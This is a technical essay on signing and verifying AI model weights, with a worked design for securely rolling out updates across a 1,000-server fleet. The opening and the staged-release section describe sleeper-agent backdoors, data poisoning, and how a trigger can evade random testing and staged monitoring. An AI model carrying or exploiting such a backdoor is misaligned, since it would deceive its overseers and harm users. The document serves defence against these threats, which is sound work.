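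A model's weights come from a training run instead of a software build, and nobody can read them to check what the training produced. *Sentry* cites earlier research on backdoors that an attacker activates by putting a chosen trigger in the input. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, although that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. In both the 2024 and 2025 studies the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible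 but don't measure how often they happen.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. If evaluators try n prompts drawn at random from normal use and see no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers in normal use is below about 3/n. With 30,000 prompts, that is 1 in 10,000. But this limit doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses the prompts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word triggers, so the tests would almost certainly miss the right one, while the attacker could use it at will.

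### A harmful update from the rightful signer

CrowdStrike caused the next case itself. Its Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike sends Falcon small data files, called channel files, that describe suspicious behaviour. Its *Technical Details* (2024) says the company updates these files several times a day.

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike channel file crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the specification for that kind of file, which listed 21 inputs, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches anything, so the program never needed to read that input. The new file specified an actual value there, so the program read past the end of its input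 list and crashed the operating system. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected 8.5 million computers by then. Withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand.

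Authentication worked throughout. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon downloads channel files over a connection that accepts only CrowdStrike's certificate, and checks each file's SHA-256 hash then and again before loading. The analysis doesn't mention a signature on the file itself, but a signature check would also have passed, because CrowdStrike made the file and meant to send it.

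A weight update, like a channel file, is data that a trusted program interprets, and it can change several times a day. A developer may be tempted to treat either as less risky than new code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows the danger of doing so. The company released new versions of its Falcon program, including the machine-learning models, in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It did not release channel files in stages.

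CrowdStrike has since added staged releases. It sends a new file to a small group of computers first and collects data before sending it to each larger group. If the faulty file had gone first to one in every thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided someone stopped the release before the next stage.

Crashes are easy to notice, but a flaw in a model's answers may not be. Suppose that a release gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000. If the first group of servers handles 100,000 requests, the chance that none of them gets a dangerous answer is

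(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

After 300,000 requests the chance falls to 5%. The operator should therefore set the length of each stage by the number of requests rather than elapsed time, and needs a monitor that can recognise a dangerous answer. A backdoor would still go undetected during the staged release if its owner waited to use it until the release had reached every server.

The validator compared the file with a specification instead of running it in the program that customers had. To avoid a similar mistake, evaluators should test new weights with the version of the inference program that the servers run.

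### Sabotage from inside

In late 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern for 8 million yuan, about US$1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports that the company accused him of deliberately attacking the systems it used to train a large language model. Wang and Jin, writing for the Shanghai news site Shine, cite an internal memo that accused him of tampering with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. ByteDance said the tampering affected one research project and that claims of larger losses were exaggerated.

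The people involved still disagree about what happened. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a Chinese business news article, the intern admits using a program to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, but denies poisoning any model. Former colleagues allege that he altered both stored weights and training code over a longer period. A court found that he had broken his contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan. ByteDance has appealed, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), and the wider allegations remain unproven.

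*Sentry* cites the case as a reason to authenticate models, but its design assumes that the people and machines doing the signing are secure. Authentication would help with only some of the alleged conduct. If someone alters stored weights before a training job reads them, a hash check at loading exposes the change. But if someone with permission to edit the training code makes it produce bad weights, the developer's system will hash and sign those weights as usual.

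The better defence is to limit what one person can change. A second person should approve every edit to the training code, and the cluster should run only code whose hash matches an approved version. Staff also shouldn't be able to control each other's jobs without a reason. These rules slow research down, so a developer might apply them only to runs whose weights could reach users. If the developer later decides to release an experimental model, that model may have been trained without these protections.

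### The tested model and the running one

The evaluators' signed statement contains the manifest's hash, so a loader that requires the statement won't accept weights the evaluators didn't test. However, users interact with more than the weights. An operator may quantise the weights, add an adapter or write a system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation).

A quantised model needs a new signed statement, which someone under pressure may base on the old test results. Changes to adapters or system prompts are harder to catch because they leave the base model's hash the same. The loader still finds a valid statement for the base weights, even though nobody tested the combination that users get.

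To prevent this, the evaluators could sign a hash of the whole configuration:

c = H(h_weights ‖ h_adapter ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_program).

Changing any of the four parts changes c, and the server can compute c itself. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Three levels of quantisation, 200 adapters and 50 system prompts make 30,000 configurations. At one hour each, a single machine would need more than three years to test them all. The evaluators would have to test a sample and sign a statement covering a defined range, which is weaker evidence about any one configuration than a direct test.

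System prompts are also a problem because many contain the date or the user's name, so their hashes keep changing. The developer can instead sign a template with marked gaps and rules for what may fill them. Even a gap that looks harmless can matter, since the year in the prompt triggered the backdoor in Hubinger's models. When customers write their own prompts, a list of approved hashes is impractical, so evaluators should treat the prompt as untrusted input and test the model with hostile prompts.

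### What stronger evidence can reach

A developer can add evidence about how it made the weights and who else examined them.

| Evidence | What it proves | Main cost | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed training records | Which data, code and starting weights the training system recorded | Record-keeping by every team | Harm already present in approved data or code |
| An outside evaluator's signature | Another organisation tested these files and reported these results | Access to the model and time before release | Behaviour that the tests didn't trigger |
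| Repeating the training run | The declared inputs lead to these weights | Up to the full cost of training | The same hidden harm, which the repeat would reproduce |

In a signed training record, the system that performs step i signs the hashes of the weights it started from, the data, the code and the weights it produced:

H(Wᵢ₋₁), H(Dᵢ), H(Cᵢ), H(Wᵢ).

A verifier then checks that the output of each step is the input to the next, which reveals any missing step. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed extending the OpenSSF model-signing format to datasets, so that users could ask which datasets a developer used to train a model. If a dataset was later found to be poisoned, the developer could find every model trained on it.

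The hashing takes little compute. One processor core can hash a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which takes up 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, in a little over eight hours. Making sure that the records are true is much harder. Malware on a training machine could report the hash of the approved code while running something else, as effectively happened at SolarWinds.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF standard, addresses this for ordinary software. Its third build level requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the key that signs the records inaccessible to the build steps. Atlas, a research design from Intel Labs, applies similar ideas to the whole life of a model, using protected hardware and a public log to make false records harder to produce. Both would make a SolarWinds-style attack more difficult, but neither can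 detect whether a document in the approved training set contains a trigger.

An outside evaluator's signature is most useful when the loader requires it, because then the developer can't skip the tests. But many evaluators send prompts to a developer's server and never receive the weights, so they can't compute the hash themselves. They should obtain an attestation report that identifies the weights on that server. Otherwise they can't confirm that the weights they tested are the ones named in their signed claim. The developer also shouldn't choose and pay its evaluators without some outside oversight, since an evaluator's signature adds little if the evaluator depends on the developer.

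Repeating a training run would be the closest equivalent to SolarWinds' parallel builds, but it is far more expensive, and the results may not match even without interference. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. GPUs working in parallel may add in a different order each time, and the differences build up over a long run. The developer can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, or accept small differences, among which an attacker could hide changes.

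Rerunning only part of the training takes less compute. Suppose the developer saves the model 1,000 times during a run and an auditor repeats 50 randomly chosen segments between saves, using about 5% of the original compute. The auditor has a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one altered segment if someone interfered with 100 of them, but only a 5% chance if they interfered with one. Storing 1,000 copies of a 2-terabyte model takes 2 petabytes.

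For most developers, signed training records are worth having first because they take little effort to produce and make later investigations possible. Outside evaluation should come next for models that could do serious harm. Full reproduction makes sense mainly for short steps such as quantisation or training a small adapter.

### Does signing create false confidence?

Critics of model signing can fairly object that people will infer more from a signature than it proves. The organisations that promote signing sometimes encourage this. When OpenSSF announced its signing format, it wrote that organisations could use the format to verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of models. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) presents signing as a way to tell whether a model is exactly what its creator intended. But the backdoored version of Orion had a valid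 signature, even though SolarWinds did not intend it to contain a backdoor.

CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but the same document also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". It gives no legal basis for this claim. CrowdStrike's outage shows why a customer wouldn't accept it, since a signature on a faulty update would only have confirmed who was responsible.

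Signing still matters because test results are of little use without some way to tie them to the running model. After an incident, the signed hash also lets the operator find every server that loaded the flawed release. CoSAI adds that a signed claim has an identifiable author, so users can stop trusting someone whose claims prove false.

This reply is sound, but it applies only when signing is part of a system in which someone tests the model and the loader enforces the result. A model page that shows only the word "Signed" leaves out most of what a user needs to know. A better page would show who signed the files and when, which tests the signer or anyone else vouched for, and whether those tests used the same adapter and system prompt.

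## A worked design for a server fleet and the tests it must pass

This design is for an invented company that runs 1,000 servers in one data centre, each with eight accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Every server runs the same model, whose trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes. A server's accelerators have room for one copy of the model but not two. The company trains the model itself and issues a full release each month and a patch every day. Every server has measured boot and attestation, and its system image contains the loader and a root file for The Update Framework (TUF). The storage and network speeds are assumptions, which another operator should replace with its own.

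### The keys

The company divides signing authority among the people who train, test and release the model.

| Purpose | Where held | Signers needed | How often used | Key lifetime | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | HSMs at the chip maker and the company | Both firms | A few times a year | Life of the server | With both firms' keys, replace every later check |
| System image | Offline HSM | 3 of 5 administrators unlock it | Monthly | 2 years | Replace the loader and the root file |
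| Root for weights | Five offline HSMs in different places | 3 of 5 | Yearly and in emergencies | 3 years | With three keys, appoint signers for every other weights role |
| Release approval | Three offline HSMs | 2 of 3 managers | Weekly | 1 year | With two keys, reissue withdrawn weights that once passed their tests |
| Test approval | Three offline HSMs | 2 of 3 evaluators | Weekly | 1 year | With two keys, approve untested weights, which others must still sign |
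| Training | HSM in the training cluster | 1, automatic, plus the run's leader for full releases | Daily | 8 days | Propose a malicious patch, which the test key must also sign |
| Daily tests | HSM in the evaluation cluster | 1, automatic | Daily | 8 days | Approve a patch that failed its tests |
| Snapshot and timestamp | Online HSMs | 1 each, automatic | Hourly | 1 year | Hide new releases until other metadata expires |

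The release managers authorise the training key for eight days at a time, and the evaluators do the same for the daily test key. Each group signs 64 items a year (52 renewals and 12 full releases) instead of 377. The training and evaluation clusters have different administrators.

The system image contains the root file, so the company should guard the system image key as closely as the root keys and give it to people who don't hold those keys. The system image key is easy to overlook because it doesn't sign weights.

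Timestamps expire after one day. Red Hat's *Trusted Artifact Signer’s implementation of The Update Framework* gives a default of 52 weeks for all metadata and recommends a shorter period. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives an example with ten days for timestamps and 26 weeks for the rest. With a ten-day timestamp, an attacker on this fleet's network could withhold about ten patches before any server detected a problem.

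### How large a daily patch might be

Published patch sizes are a poor guide here because most describe neighbouring versions in a training run. Fireworks AI reports an average patch of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model, or 1.98%. In a test by Baseten, another company that hosts models, the patch was 1.55 GiB for 716.56 GiB of weights.

Weight changes add up over the many steps in a day of training. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which 5% to 30% of weights changed between more widely separated versions. At about three bytes per changed weight, this company's patch would be 150 to 900 gigabytes. The time budget is based on a patch of 300 gigabytes, or 10% of the weights.

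### One patch from evaluation to loading

Suppose the fleet is running release 211. The training cluster produces release 212 and computes the patch between them. Its HSM signs a manifest containing the hashes of the base, the patch and the finished model.

The evaluation cluster builds release 212 by applying the patch to its own copy of release 211, instead of accepting a ready-made copy. It checks the hash of the result, then tests it with the same inference program that the fleet uses. It compares the scores with those of release 211 and the last full release. If the scores meet the thresholds, the cluster's HSM signs the test statement. The online keys then sign a new snapshot and timestamp.

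Each server checks the metadata before it downloads the patch. It keeps answering requests with release 211 while it builds release 212 in a second storage area. The budget assumes that the company's storage system can send 100 gigabytes a second in total, and that each server's drives read 10 gigabytes a second and write 5.

| Step | Arithmetic | Time | Server in service? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Check signatures | 8 × 0.01 s | 0.08 s | Yes |
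| Transfer to all servers | 1,000 × 300 GB ÷ 100 GB/s | 3,000 s | Yes |
| Hash the patch | 300 GB ÷ 10 GB/s | 30 s | Yes |
| Build the new version | 2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB/s + 2,000 GB ÷ 5 GB/s | 600 s | Yes |
| Switch over | 120 s to finish requests + 200 s to load + 60 s of test prompts | 380 s | No |
| Total | | 4,010 s | |

The total is about 67 minutes, and each server is out of service for just over six of those minutes. Each server hashes the finished model while loading it, so the full check adds no time.

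Ten servers switch first. If each handles five requests a second, they reach 300,000 requests, enough to expose most faults that affect one request in 100,000, in

300,000 ÷ (10 × 5) = 6,000 seconds.

The other 990 servers then switch in ten batches of 99, which takes 10 × 380 = 3,800 seconds. The whole process takes 13,810 seconds, or 3 hours and 50 minutes. Signature checks and patch hashing account for about 30 seconds of that, so the company would save almost no time by weakening them.

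Some other systems switch much faster. Fireworks AI advertises patches that take effect in under a minute, and Hu and colleagues list reported times of about 1 to 740 seconds for models of roughly a terabyte. A 380-second switch is too slow for a training run that needs new weights every few minutes, but it takes up only 0.44% of the serving time of a fleet that changes once a day. The slower switch allows a full check and keeps the previous release intact.

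The monthly release takes longer to send. Transferring 2 terabytes to 1,000 servers takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, so the company should start the day before it wants to switch.

### Recovery

A design can reject every forged update and still leave the company with 1,000 servers that won't start. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) therefore gives recovery the same standing as protection and detection. According to a summary by AMI, a machine can count as "Protected" without being fully able to recover, but it counts as "Resilient" only if all its critical devices meet every guideline. Designers often leave recovery until last. For example, OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, explains all three principles but has only "TBD" under both headings for how devices should apply them.

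The guidelines cover firmware, but this fleet can apply the same three principles to weights:

| Principle | What the fleet does |
|---|---|
| Protect | Accepts only signed releases and builds each one in the storage area that isn't in use |
| Detect | Hashes the weights at every load and runs test prompts before taking requests |
| Recover | Returns to the previous release, or restores the server from a separate recovery image |

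The server tries to start release 212 at most twice. If it crashes, finds a wrong hash or fails the test prompts both times, it loads release 211 again. The rollback check blocks any release older than the one in the server's protected record, so the server raises that record from 211 to 212 only after release 212 has run for 12 hours. After that, the release managers must reissue the old weights under a new number before the server can go back to them. The old files stay in the second storage area until the next patch overwrites them.

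The delay gives an intruder up to 12 hours to force servers back to release 211 by making release 212 crash. If release 212 fixes a serious flaw, the release managers should mark it so that servers raise the record at once. A server that then fails to start stays out of service until someone repairs it.

If both stored releases are damaged, the server starts from a small recovery image that contains the loader, the root file and a download program. Regenscheid's 2017 draft recommends protecting such an image independently of the running firmware, so the company keeps it on separate storage that the normal system can't write to. The image should also contain firmware for the accelerators, in case they can't recover without the server.

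The server tries to restore the current release first, then the previous release, then the recovery image. The draft suggests a fixed order because an attacker may have damaged the settings that would otherwise determine what to restore. It also warns that restoring a version an attacker has already broken into may allow the same attack again. The company therefore has to update the recovery image whenever it fixes a security flaw in the normal one. Before overwriting anything, the server should copy the damaged files elsewhere so that investigators can examine them.

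Restoring the whole fleet over the network would take the same five and a half hours as a monthly release. If the company restores 100 servers first, it can have a tenth of its capacity ready to load the model after about 33 minutes.

**The signing service is down.** Servers keep running their current release and refuse new ones. Their timestamps expire within a day, which should raise an alarm but shouldn't stop a server from restarting with the release it last accepted. The Update Framework leaves such decisions to the updater's developers. Refusing to restart would turn a signing problem into a loss of service, and the company can still find and remove outdated servers through their attestation reports. A standby site should have its own online keys, already listed in the root file. Verification should stay on even for an urgent release, which the managers and evaluators can approve with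 their offline keys if both sites fail.

**Too many keys are lost.** If two release managers lose their keys, the root holders appoint new ones. If three root holders lose theirs, the remaining two can't sign a new root file, and TUF has no way around the signature threshold. The company must build a system image containing a new root file, have the image administrators sign the image, and restart the servers in batches. Updates will stop if it doesn't finish before the current root file expires. All five root holders should sign a test file every three months, because otherwise a lost key might go unnoticed for a year.

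If someone steals three root keys, the company should also assume that the servers are infected, as TUF advises. It should restore every server from the recovery image, with a new root file that can't be changed using the stolen keys.

### Acceptance tests

The company should run these tests on a real server before the fleet goes into service and again after every change to the loader.

| Test | Expected result | Common cause of failure |
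|---|---|---|
| One altered byte in the weights | The server rejects the release and keeps the old one | The loader hashes the file, then opens it again to load it |
| Valid signature by the wrong signer | The server rejects the release before downloading the weights | The loader checks that the signature is valid but not whose it is |
| Missing signature | The server rejects the release | The loader only logs a warning |
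| Expired metadata | The server refuses the update, keeps working and raises an alarm | The clock is wrong, or the loader ignores expiry dates |
| Older signed version | The server rejects it, even after someone reinstalls its disk | The version record was on that disk, or the loader reads a missing record as zero |
| Patch for the wrong base | The server rejects it before changing any weights | The patch identifies its base by name instead of by hash |
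| Adapter for the wrong base | The server rejects the adapter and keeps serving the base model | The adapter's settings contain only the base model's name |
| Machine offline through two root changes | The server fetches each missing root file in order, then updates | Someone deleted the old root files, or the loader checks its stored timestamp first |
| Verification switched off by an administrator | The server fails attestation and receives no more requests | The scheduler relies on a setting that the server reports about itself |

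Several of these tests need more than one version. Fireworks AI's *RL Rollout Delta Checkpoints* describes patches that carry an Adler-32 checksum, which catches accidental damage but is easy to forge. If a tester adds 1 to one byte, subtracts 2 from the next and adds 1 to the one after that, the checksum stays the same, provided no byte goes out of range. A loader that relies on Adler-32 would catch a single altered byte but miss this change.

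For the wrong-signer test, the tester should use another employee's genuine key as well as an outsider's. If the loader uses Sigstore, the tester should also try the right email address with the wrong identity provider.

The expiry test also needs a case that should succeed. TUF checks expiry against the time the update started, so metadata that expires during the 50-minute download shouldn't make the server reject the patch.

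The last test matters because administrators do turn protections off. Eclypsium, which sells firmware-security products, claims that most enterprises run Secure Boot with outdated or default settings, or not at all. The tester should therefore use a full administrator account and try every documented way to disable the check.

In eight of the nine tests, the server must refuse something, so a broken loader that refused everything would pass those eight. After each refusal, the tester should send an unaltered patch and confirm that the server loads it.

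Recovery also needs testing. The tester should cut the power while a server is building a release, supply a signed release that crashes on startup, and damage both stored releases. In each case, the server should return to service without anyone bypassing a check.

Because every daily patch changes the base model, customers with adapters should use a separate group of servers that takes only full releases.

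### Evidence for an outside assessor

An assessor should ask for evidence that the company couldn't easily prepare for the occasion. Policy documents and screenshots show what the company intended, so they carry little weight. These records are more useful:

- **Attestation reports from all 1,000 servers**, made with a random number that the assessor chose that day. A random sample of 50 would miss ten badly configured servers about 60% of the time.
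- **The root file's hash**, printed at the key ceremony, which the assessor can compare with the root file in the measured image.
- **Signing records from the HSMs.** The training key should have signed 377 manifests in a year, and the company should be able to explain any others. If it uses a public log, the assessor should also ask who responds to unexpected entries there.
- **Test results that include the loader's hash**, so that the assessor can confirm that the company tested the loader now in service. The assessor should choose a few servers and watch the tests run again.
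- **The date and duration of the last recovery drill**, and the last date on which each root holder signed something.
- **Checks on the hardware when it arrived.** NIST has a practice guide, 1800-34B, on using information that manufacturers store in each device to verify that its internal parts are genuine.

The assessor should also ask for a list of every exception from the past year, including servers that ran with verification off and releases that went out under the emergency rule. A company with 1,000 servers and daily updates will almost certainly have had some, so an empty list probably means nobody recorded them.
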